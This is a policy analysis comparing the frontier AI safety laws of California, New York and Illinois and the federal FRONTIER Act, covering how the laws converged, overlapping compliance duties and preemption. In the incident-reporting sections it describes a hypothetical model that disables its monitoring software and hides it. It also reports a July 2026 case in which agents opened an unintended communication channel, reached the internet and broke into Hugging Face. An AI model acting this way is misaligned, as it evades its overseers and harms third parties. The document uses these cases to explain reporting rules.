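On December 9, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a marked-up draft that crossed out the entire RAISE Act and replaced it with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. The new text dropped the ban on unsafe releases and the provisions on distilled models, and it used California's revenue test, reporting deadline and penalties. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and two other outlets separately reported the copying, citing sources who had reviewed the draft, and City & State obtained a copy.

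Legislators disliked the proposal. Bores and Gounardes had wanted a stronger law than California's, and people close to the talks told City & State that a veto looked likely if Hochul would not compromise. She compromised before signing the act on December 19. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the result as California's text with a handful of changes that strengthen it, including the 72-hour deadline and the new oversight office. The sponsors did not get back the release ban or the test based on computing costs.

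Morrison Foerster quotes Hochul as saying that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Bores emphasized what legislators had added, arguing that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

Lapowsky pointed out that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant. When a state copies a privacy law, its residents gain rights that another state's law would not give them. SB 53 already required the large developers to publish safety frameworks that New Yorkers could read, so the main addition would be a second attorney general who could penalize violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first draft and vetoing the bill. Legislators negotiated changes that made the final act considerably more useful than that draft, especially the office's power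 to write new rules.

### How Illinois adopted the same structure

Illinois legislators had also started with different terms. An earlier bill, HB 3506, covered developers that had spent $100 million on computing in the previous year, according to CSIS. SB 315 instead used the same two thresholds as California's law and New York's rewritten one.

Illinois's drafters seem to have used both laws. Illinois's whistleblower rules resemble California's, and New York's law has none. Illinois's registration requirement and $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations resemble New York's. New York's additions to California's text had therefore begun to spread too.

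The bill passed with support from both parties, 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to the law firm Akerman. Governor Pritzker signed the legislature's text, including the audit, without demanding a rewrite as Hochul had.

In April 2026, OpenAI backed a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed that bill (Fortune, 2026). The following month, OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

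### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In March 2025, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the White House for relief from state frontier rules. By May 2026, he instead wanted large states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" while Congress was deadlocked. He called this plan "reverse federalism" in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

Lehane said he had modeled the plan on the industry's work on data privacy. Technology lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical privacy laws when Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as favors to the industry, partly because they prevented individuals from suing. Lehane argued that the frontier laws were relatively strong and would help reassure the public.

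He also told Politico that OpenAI had had particular success working through governors. He thought Newsom and Hochul were sensitive to the risk that a very strict law would deprive their states of some of AI's economic benefits. A lobbyist has reason to overstate his influence, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

After Pritzker signed the Illinois law, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane gave each state a part in the plan: California wrote the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. He wrote that states should all require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that other additions could lead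 to "policy creep and a patchwork of state laws".

By this standard, California and New York have only two of the three elements. If other states followed Lehane's advice, they would copy Illinois, and those two would have to add an audit requirement to match.

The process was also less orderly than his account suggests. California's legislators had put an audit requirement in SB 53 and then removed it, while New York's sponsors had wanted one from the start. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that he was surprised to see OpenAI support audits in Illinois. He would have expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, without audits. Calvin had clashed with OpenAI over SB 53, and he described its work on state laws before Illinois as "extremely reactive and haphazard".

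In an opinion article in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI called SB 315 "reverse federalism in action" and said it had engaged with policymakers as the bill took shape. This shows that OpenAI had some access to them, but not which provisions it influenced.

### Rival explanations

Imitation is one of at least five explanations for the similarity of the three laws. Each predicts something different.

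| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Other states imitated California | Bills change to match SB 53 after Newsom signs it, even in arbitrary details |
| The same companies lobbied for one text | Companies support the same bill in each state, and provisions they dislike disappear |
| The laws codify what developers already did | The duties match existing company practice, whichever state acts first |
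| Legislators and advocacy groups coordinated | Similar bills appear in several states before any of them becomes law |
| Officials feared a veto or federal preemption | Bills become milder when a governor or the federal government threatens them |

Imitation is the explanation with the best textual evidence. The compute threshold is weak evidence, because each state could have taken it from the Biden administration's order. The other numbers are stronger evidence. New York's June 2025 bill set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and its rewrite used California's threshold of more than 50. There is no obvious reason for two states to choose 50 independently. The same is true of the $500 million revenue test, which replaced a spending test in New York and differed from the test in Illinois's earlier bill.

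CSIS also found that SB 53 was the first of the state bills it examined to list a model's escape from human control as a risk. New York, Illinois and an unenacted Massachusetts bill added it later.

**Lobbying** explains why the rewrite weakened New York's bill. Tech:NYC asked for alignment with California and welcomed the result as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC (2025)). David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the RAISE Act, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The same week Hochul rewrote the bill, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running an advertisement against Bores, then a candidate for Congress. The group accused his bill of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules".

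The money doesn't prove that lobbyists dictated the text. Bores had also held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul, and her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations did not affect her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, so Hochul's first draft went further than the group had asked. The companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while major trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported different approaches in Illinois.

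The safety framework became the center of all three laws partly because several developers already published one, which made the requirement easy for them to meet and easy for legislators to defend. CSIS concluded that modest bills "that mirror industrial practice" became law while more demanding ones failed. It also cited research by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that companies' own frameworks had much in common with the EU's code of practice.

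But company practice cannot explain why the state laws share numbers, since no developer's safety policy requires a $500 million revenue threshold for state regulation. It also cannot explain why Illinois now requires an audit.

Coordination among legislators and advocates may explain why state bills were similar before SB 53 became law. During 2025, legislators in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois considered bills with provisions for published safety plans and third-party audits. CSIS reports that lawmakers in different states coordinated their work and that many of the same advocacy groups took part, some with the same funders.

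The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three enacted laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", with each state supplying a different layer. The laws complement one another, but their history makes a joint plan unlikely. New York's sponsors resisted California's text, and California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 months before legislators filed the final Illinois bill.

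Fear of a veto clearly affected the legislators. Wiener wrote a narrower bill after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's sponsors accepted most of SB 53 because Hochul could have vetoed their bill. That fear explains why legislators made concessions, but not why Hochul offered them California's text instead of a weaker version of their own bill.

Fear of federal preemption is a weaker explanation. Copying California was unlikely to help a state avoid federal attention, because a draft of Trump's executive order described SB 53 itself as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Illinois also passed a stricter law five months after Trump signed the final order.

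### What CSIS means by coevolution

CSIS attributes convergence to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on several sets of rules at about the same time. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani coauthored the California report and was a vice chair of another of the code's working groups.

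CSIS was arguing mainly against the Brussels effect here, rather than the California effect. It was trying to explain why nine documents from US states, the EU and the industry had so much in common, and it doubted that the EU had exported its rules to everyone else. Shared experts are a good explanation for such broad similarities, such as the idea of a published safety framework.

For the US bills, CSIS also suggested a "lock-in effect" from the final version of SB 53. Once California had settled on less controversial terms, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward them. Both explanations can be right, since the general approach may have developed in several places at once, while the thresholds and much of the wording came from California.

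### What the order of events can tell us

New York comes close to a before-and-after test. Its legislature passed one bill in June 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and Hochul proposed California's wording in December. Neither company practice nor the network of experts changed enough in those six months to explain a near-verbatim copy, so the evidence that New York copied California is about as strong as such evidence can be.

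The dates are much less useful for explaining Hochul's motives. She may have wanted a common standard for its own sake, or she may have given the industry what it asked for, and either motive would have produced the same draft at the same time. The two motives are also hard to separate in principle, because the industry was lobbying for New York to copy California.

The patchwork argument may have helped to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Opponents of the RAISE Act warned that separate state rules would burden companies, and Hochul responded with a rule that was mostly the same as California's. Her response shows that a state can act on the industry's concern without waiting for Congress.

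In Illinois, OpenAI apparently joined an effort that was already underway. Legislators had filed bills with safety frameworks, incident reports and audits by February 2026, three months before the company endorsed SB 315. In April, OpenAI was still supporting the liability bill. OpenAI's endorsement may have made the final bill easier to pass, and MultiState thought this "sudden change of heart" had helped.

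The timing also fits poorly with Bradford's account of how a rule moves from company practice into law. Hochul proposed her rewrite three weeks before SB 53 took effect, so developers were not yet bound by the rule she wanted to copy. Many were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but they had not first adjusted to California's law and then asked New York to impose the same costs on their rivals.

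### A small sample and a milder rule

Two states followed California, and the second could learn from the first, but two are too few to show that California's influence will extend across the country. Democrats led all three states, and Politico noted that OpenAI could hardly shape state laws nationwide without Republicans. The near-unanimous vote in Illinois shows that Republican legislators will support such a law in a Democratic-led state. In Utah, a Republican proposed a bill similar to California's, but no Republican-led state has yet passed a law based on California's template.

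Bills that stalled offer only a limited comparison. Massachusetts legislators adopted California's thresholds in S. 2630, while Michigan's HB 4668 kept its own. Michigan's bill might have moved toward California's text, as New York's did, if it had come closer to passing. Its differences are therefore weak evidence that California had no influence there.

Vogel also described a race toward stricter rules, which the frontier laws fit only in part. No state had a frontier law before SB 53, so each of the three laws increased regulation. But California's example made New York's law weaker than the bills legislators had already written. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" had "suddenly become the ceiling".

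The version of SB 53 that other states copied lacked much of what had made SB 1047 controversial, including the power to stop a dangerous release. The spread of SB 53 shows that states will copy a disclosure law that parts of the industry support, but it offers little evidence that they would copy one the industry strongly opposed.

Illinois went beyond both earlier laws by keeping its audit requirement. If California or New York adopted it, the result would look more like Vogel's race to the top, with Illinois as the leader.

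## Complying with all three laws at once

A developer can obey the California, New York and Illinois laws at the same time, because none of them forbids anything that another requires. The third premise of the patchwork argument, that developers will find the differences costly or impossible to reconcile, is therefore only partly right. New York and Illinois do add some cost, because they require filings, fees and an audit beyond what California already requires, but the evidence on how much is poor.

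### The strictest-rule method

A company that faces several versions of a duty can follow the strictest one everywhere. If one state allows 15 days for a report and another allows three, a report filed within three days satisfies both. After Pritzker signed the Illinois law, an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' work, advised frontier developers to build a single compliance program for the three states and plan their incident response around the shortest deadline. The article attributed the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to Illinois, but California and New York have the same one.

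| Duty | Version to follow | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | New York's, which requires detail on each topic | Nothing |
| Transparency report | Illinois's, with machine-readable summaries | Nothing |
| Incident report | New York's and Illinois's, within 72 hours | A copy for each state |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | A copy for each state |
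| Whistleblower protection | California's | Notices that tell staff their rights in California and Illinois |
| Registration | Illinois's, every year | A filing and a fee in both New York and Illinois |
| Audit | Illinois's, every year from 2028 | A redacted report for Illinois |

The method also settles a doubt about the summaries of internal risks, because a developer that reports every three months doesn't need any state to agree to its schedule. It would only have to write four summaries a year, and sending each one to three agencies would make twelve submissions.

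Even if a developer follows the strictest rule, each state's penalties apply separately. A large developer that failed to report an incident to any of the three states could owe up to $1 million in each for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the total could reach $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million in both New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit may also expose a developer to penalties elsewhere, because it has to publish a summary of the findings. If the auditor found that the developer had ignored its own framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could learn of it from the summary.

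### Where the method fails

The strictest-rule method cannot resolve a true conflict, such as when one state orders a developer to publish what another orders it to keep secret, because neither duty is stricter. The three frontier laws avoid this problem by letting developers redact the documents they publish. A developer may remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The Illinois text capitalizes "State" in that last clause, so the word probably refers only to Illinois, but the other grounds would cover most of what another state might want kept secret.

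The closest thing to a conflict arises when a developer runs a model for a federal agency under a contract that bars it from telling outsiders about any failure. Only California's law, SB 53, lets such a contract take precedence. In New York and Illinois, the developer might have to break either the contract or the state law, unless a court found that federal law overrode the state duty. Both states could remove this risk by copying one sentence from SB 53.

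Mismatched definitions cause a different difficulty, because a company that adopts one state's definition of a term may miss something that another state's definition covers. In one small example, California's whistleblower chapter covers all foundation models and counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property. A company that used Illinois's narrower definition to decide which employees to protect could leave out people whom California covers, but it can avoid this by using California's definition in both states.

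The method also can't reduce the number of duties a company owes separately to each state. A developer that registers in Illinois every year still has to file in New York, and paying one state's fee does not reduce the other's. Sacks complained about this burden, and identical laws would not remove it.

### A worked example from January 2027

Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a developer in San Francisco discovers that one of its frontier models has been disabling the software that monitors it and hiding what it did. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and nobody has been hurt. The developer's safety team concludes that the behavior materially increases catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident. The model is available in all three states.

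All three reporting duties apply by then. New York's and Illinois's began on January 1, three days before the discovery. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the date for Illinois.

The deadlines for this incident are as follows:

- **California:** The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. Leaving out the day of discovery, the fifteenth day is Tuesday, January 19.
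- **New York:** The developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. The deadline is Thursday, January 7, at 9:00 a.m. in San Francisco, which is noon in New York.
- **Illinois:** The developer has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The deadline is the same moment on Thursday, 11:00 a.m. in Illinois.

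A report by Thursday morning would therefore be on time everywhere, with 12 days to spare in California.

The answer changes if the developer had good reason to suspect the incident earlier. Suppose an engineer saw convincing signs of it at 3:00 p.m. on Saturday, January 2, and colleagues confirmed it on Monday. Illinois's 72 hours would then run from Saturday to 3:00 p.m. on Tuesday, January 5. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives both starting points without ranking them, so a cautious company would meet the Tuesday deadline there too. California's deadline would probably still be January 19. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened. Hochul had proposed the same rule for New York, but legislators persuaded her to accept the broader one.

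If the developer discovers on Monday morning that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to report it in every state. The deadline is 9:00 a.m. San Francisco time on Tuesday, January 5.

| What the developer knows | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the incident on Monday at 9:00 a.m., with no earlier signs | January 19 | January 7, 9:00 a.m. | January 7, 9:00 a.m. |
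| Has good reason to believe it on Saturday at 3:00 p.m. and confirms it on Monday | January 19 | January 5, 3:00 p.m. | January 5, 3:00 p.m. |
| Discovers an imminent danger on Monday at 9:00 a.m. | January 5, 9:00 a.m. | January 5, 9:00 a.m. | January 5, 9:00 a.m. |

All times in the table are San Francisco time.

The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. If it learned of the danger at 2:00 p.m. on Wednesday, it would have until 2:00 p.m. on Thursday to warn the authorities. The ordinary 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have passed five hours before that, so a developer that put the ordinary report aside to deal with the emergency would be late in both states.

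### Whether one report can serve all three states

The developer could write one report for all three states. Each state's form will require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reasons will be the same in all three states because their definitions are the same.

The developer would have to send the report to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new AI office, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. None of the laws lets a developer satisfy the duty by reporting to another state.

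The warning about imminent danger is simpler because it need not go to the agency that handles ordinary reports. If the danger were a nationwide cyberattack, one call to the FBI might satisfy all three states. Illinois clearly requires the ordinary report as well. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule for warnings, which leaves some doubt about whether the warning replaces the report, but a developer could avoid that doubt by sending both.

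A developer that reports after three days will know less than one that reports after 15. But all three states accept amended reports, a provision that Davis Wright Tremaine noted in New York's law. The developer could send a short notice within three days and add the results of its investigation later.

The agencies could make compliance harder by asking for different amounts of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to handle incident information and how detailed safety frameworks should be among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. New York and Illinois have to make the same choices. If each state decides separately, companies could face three different forms under three nearly identical laws.

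### When only one state requires a report

An event that qualifies in one state will usually qualify in all three, but there are exceptions. Suppose the developer in the example reported on January 7 and then found on January 12 that a faulty log had misled its engineers. California would not have required the report, but New York and Illinois still would have, because the company's belief was reasonable at the time.

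New York's law also has a narrower reach because it covers only models with some link to the state. A developer could train a model in Texas, use it only inside its California offices and have no obligations under New York's law. Illinois's definition of a frontier developer has no such geographic limit, although the Constitution may limit how far the state can enforce its law. The developer would therefore have to report a false alarm involving this model only in Illinois.

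The company could send that report only to Illinois or send copies to the other states as a precaution. None of the laws prohibits an unnecessary report, and California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold. But an unnecessary report might not be confidential, because California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests and a false alarm might not count as one. California's longer deadline lets a developer wait for its investigation before deciding whether to report there.

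Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model is released to the public, since developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. His example is a July 2026 incident that began when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

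It is doubtful whether any of the three states requires developers to report an incident like this. Without deaths or injuries, it would most likely have to fall under the definition's deception category. A lawyer could argue that the agents had not deceived their developer, or that their behavior did not materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The paper contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The states' shared definition makes compliance easier for developers, but it also means that no state has a stricter rule to cover incidents the others miss.

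### Sharing reports between states

Narayan proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential reports on frontier AI. New York is a practical place to start because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator and its law already allows the office to share reports widely.

The three laws differ on whether a state may share the information it receives with other states. New York's office may send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include agencies in other states. California and Illinois may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. In Illinois, the last group probably means the state's own agencies, and California's wording is most naturally read the same way. Neither list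 mentions the summaries of internal risks. New York could therefore send information to the other two under its present law, but they might need to amend theirs to do the same.

Sharing would help a state that would otherwise learn of an incident late or not at all. In the January example, New York could alert California on January 7, up to 12 days before the developer had to. New York could also pass on a summary of internal risks to a state that has no frontier law and so receives no reports.

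Sharing reports between states would not reduce the developer's work under the present laws. SB 53 requires the developer itself to report to California, even if New York has already sent a copy. To save companies the extra filings, the states would have to agree that a report to one counts as a report to all, and California and Illinois would probably have to amend their laws. All three states already similarly let a developer meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved.

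Each copy of a report also creates another chance of a leak, which matters if the report describes a weakness that others could exploit. New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public records law, but it cannot control the records law of the receiving state. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before they pass on a report, while New York's office "may consider" them. A sharing agreement would need common confidentiality rules before companies could trust it.

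### What developers publish

OpenAI has put its commitments to several regulators in one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. The framework's stated purpose is to cover "specific regulatory obligations". It deals with cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also has sections on security, model reporting, outside experts and responsibility within the company, and its section on critical safety incidents covers detection, investigation and external reporting.

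Mondaq's article says OpenAI expressly designed the framework to align with the three state laws. This may overstate the role of New York and Illinois. CIO Dive, a trade news site, linked the framework to California's law and noted that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice the previous summer. The framework's contents fit this account, because it covers harmful manipulation, which is a risk in the EU's code but not a catastrophic risk under any of the state laws. Even so, a framework that satisfies California should need little change for the other two states.

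Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are in a similar position. SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework since January 2026, and each company could reuse its California framework in New York and Illinois. Writing a separate version for each state would have little benefit and some risk. Each law penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that published two frameworks for the same model might have to follow both. Any difference between them could also suggest that one was misleading.

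Withholding a model from a state would be stronger evidence that the laws are hard to reconcile, but it would be an odd response to these laws. A company could escape New York's law by keeping a model entirely out of the state, but it would lose one of the country's largest markets to avoid some paperwork. Withholding a model from Illinois could avoid registration for that model, but the company would still be a frontier developer because the definition depends on training the model, regardless of where people can use it.

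Engine, the startup lobbying group, mentioned no withheld model or separate state version in its review of the 2026 legislative sessions, though it had good reason to publicize either. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because Engine was writing mainly about startups and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

### What the second and third laws add to the cost

A developer that complies with SB 53 has already done much of the expensive work, such as assessing catastrophic risks and protecting model weights. The main additions in New York and Illinois are the shorter reporting deadline, the fees and the Illinois audit.

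*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert from April, called New York's shorter 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's law and said that New York had created another unique state standard. Three months later, Illinois adopted the same deadline, so a developer can use one process for both states. The added cost is probably modest, because California's 24-hour rule already forces a developer to have people available to recognize an emergency on a weekend or holiday.

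The fees depend on how much the states spend, and Illinois can also charge developers for any deficit from earlier years. The audit could cost much more, but the first one is not due until 2028 and such audits have no established price.

If the New York and Illinois additions cost $5 million a year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), a company just above the revenue threshold would spend about 1 percent of its revenue on them. That would be a real expense, but hardly enough to keep it out of either state.

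The official documents do not establish what companies will spend to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, is marked "Fiscal: Yes", but that label means only that the bill could affect the state's finances.

CCIA's estimate is much larger but much less relevant. Wagener, its chief economist, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this (94 percent) would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

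Those assumptions must include a large effect on growth. Federal taxes have recently taken about 17 percent of national output. At that rate, the government would collect an extra $561 billion only if the economy produced about $3.3 trillion more over the period, which is close to 1 percent of what the United States is likely to produce in a decade. Preemption might have some effect on growth, but an estimate this sensitive to its assumptions needs independent support.

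Even if Wagener's $600 billion estimate were right, it would be weak evidence about frontier laws. It covers all state AI laws, including those on hiring, insurance and chatbots, which could discourage ordinary businesses from adopting AI. Frontier laws place no duties on those businesses. The estimate also concerns the federal budget, while the third premise is about developers' spending, so it doesn't show what a company that already complies with California's law would spend to comply with New York's.

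### The effect on smaller companies

Engine worries that a standard built around the largest models "still impacts the startups that build on top of them". It gives no figures and does not explain how, but a developer might plausibly raise its prices to cover compliance, delay a release while it finishes a risk assessment, or restrict how customers can use a model. Each of these would affect startups even if they had no obligations under the standard themselves.

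The effect of the current laws is probably small. The developer spreads its compliance costs over a very large number of customers, and none of the three laws requires it to get a regulator's approval before a release. Startups may also benefit from the transparency reports, which describe a model's intended uses and restrictions and, for the largest developers, summarize its risks. A small company could not easily investigate these itself. Engine's objection is stronger against a law that could block or delay releases, because a startup that depends on one model might then have no product to sell.

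Some startups fine-tune another company's model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The laws add the computing used for fine-tuning to the computing used for the original training, so a startup might fear that a small change to someone else's model would make it a frontier developer. California and New York prevent this by basing the test on how much computing the company itself has used or intends to use. Illinois's wording is less explicit, but it also refers to a person who trains a model with computing power above the threshold. A startup that used a tiny fraction of that amount would have a strong argument that the law does not cover it.

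By contrast, a small company that trains its own frontier model has only the lighter duties, but these include incident reports, and it must meet all the deadlines in the January example. A company with thirty employees would have to send the same report as Google, to the same four recipients.

There may soon be more of these companies. Mondaq's article cites projections of about 30 models above the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Large companies will build many of those models, but as computing becomes cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross the threshold too. According to SB 53's findings, the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a fixed threshold will do this less well each year unless the legislature raises it in response to California's annual review of the definitions. If only one state raised its threshold, smaller developers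 would face the mismatched definitions that the three laws have so far mostly avoided.

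## Whether the case for federal preemption still follows

California, New York and Illinois have already avoided most differences among their frontier AI laws, so Congress does not need to override those laws to end a patchwork among them. Congress could still guarantee that the rules stay consistent. That has some value, since California is already considering tougher rules, but it is a weaker reason for preemption than the fifty rulebooks that opponents of state regulation predicted.

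The two best-known federal attempts to stop state AI laws covered more than frontier models. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). It made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, but it could not repeal any state's statute.

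### How the federal-equivalence clauses work

All three frontier laws already let a federal standard take the place of some state duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same basic procedure in each state:

1. The responsible state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
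2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal standard. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

The clauses differ in which duties they cover.

| State duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Covered | Covered | Covered |
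| Safety framework | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Independent audit | No audit duty | No audit duty | Covered |

If a federal agency required developers to report the same incidents within 72 hours, its deadline would be at least as strict as the usual one in any of the three states. If all three state agencies approved the federal rule, a developer could follow one reporting standard instead of three. This might not need an act of Congress, because federal guidance can also qualify.

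This weakens, but does not refute, the claim that only Congress can remove the differences. Each state decides whether a federal standard is good enough, and Morrison Foerster notes that state officials have broad discretion, so one agency could approve a federal rule that another rejected. In California and New York, a developer would still have to provide the state with a safety framework, whatever the federal government required.

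The clauses may also protect the state laws in court. Morrison Foerster thinks an option to follow the federal rule makes judges less likely to infer preemption where Congress has not declared it. The option would not help against a federal statute that expressly preempts the state laws, as the leading House bill would.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main duties for frontier developers as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Goodwin found that these duties largely matched the California and New York laws, and that the audit requirement was similar to the one in Illinois's bill, which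 was then awaiting the governor's signature.

The draft bill would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have enforced general laws and regulated what happened after a developer deployed a model.

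DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better. The draft barred states from keeping existing laws in effect as well as passing new ones, and a duty to assess a model's risks before release is hard to separate from developing the model. A duty to report an incident involving a released model might have survived preemption.

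Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, opposed the draft, while two technology trade groups supported it (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

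Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, still gave preventing "a patchwork of state regulations" as a reason for national rules, although most of the bill's content comes from the states. The comparison below uses the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

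| Subject | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Safety framework | Developer sets its own standards | Developer sets its own, subject to federal minimum requirements |
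| Usual incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | An incident if it causes death or injury | An incident in every case |
| Annual audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million, with each day counted as a separate violation |

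The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several ways. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The federal penalties would also apply to smaller frontier developers, whereas the states' main penalty clauses cover only large ones. A startup that had spent $1 billion on AI but earned only $60 million in three years would count as a large developer under the bill. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent less than $1 billion would not, although the states treat it as large.

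The bill adds a check on the very largest developers that no state requires. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether its safety measures were adequate. The organization would decide this by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which Illinois's auditor does not do.

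The borrowing somewhat supports the view that states are useful places to try out policy. Illinois passed its audit requirement a week before the June draft appeared, and the FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same terms for auditors' competence, independence and reports. But no developer has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois law, so Congress cannot yet learn from the results.

### What section 9(b) would stop states from doing

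Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Risk transparency:** what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, their tests and their safety practices.
- **Audits and verification:** outside checks on how developers manage catastrophic risks.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to governments about safety or security incidents involving AI models.

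States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

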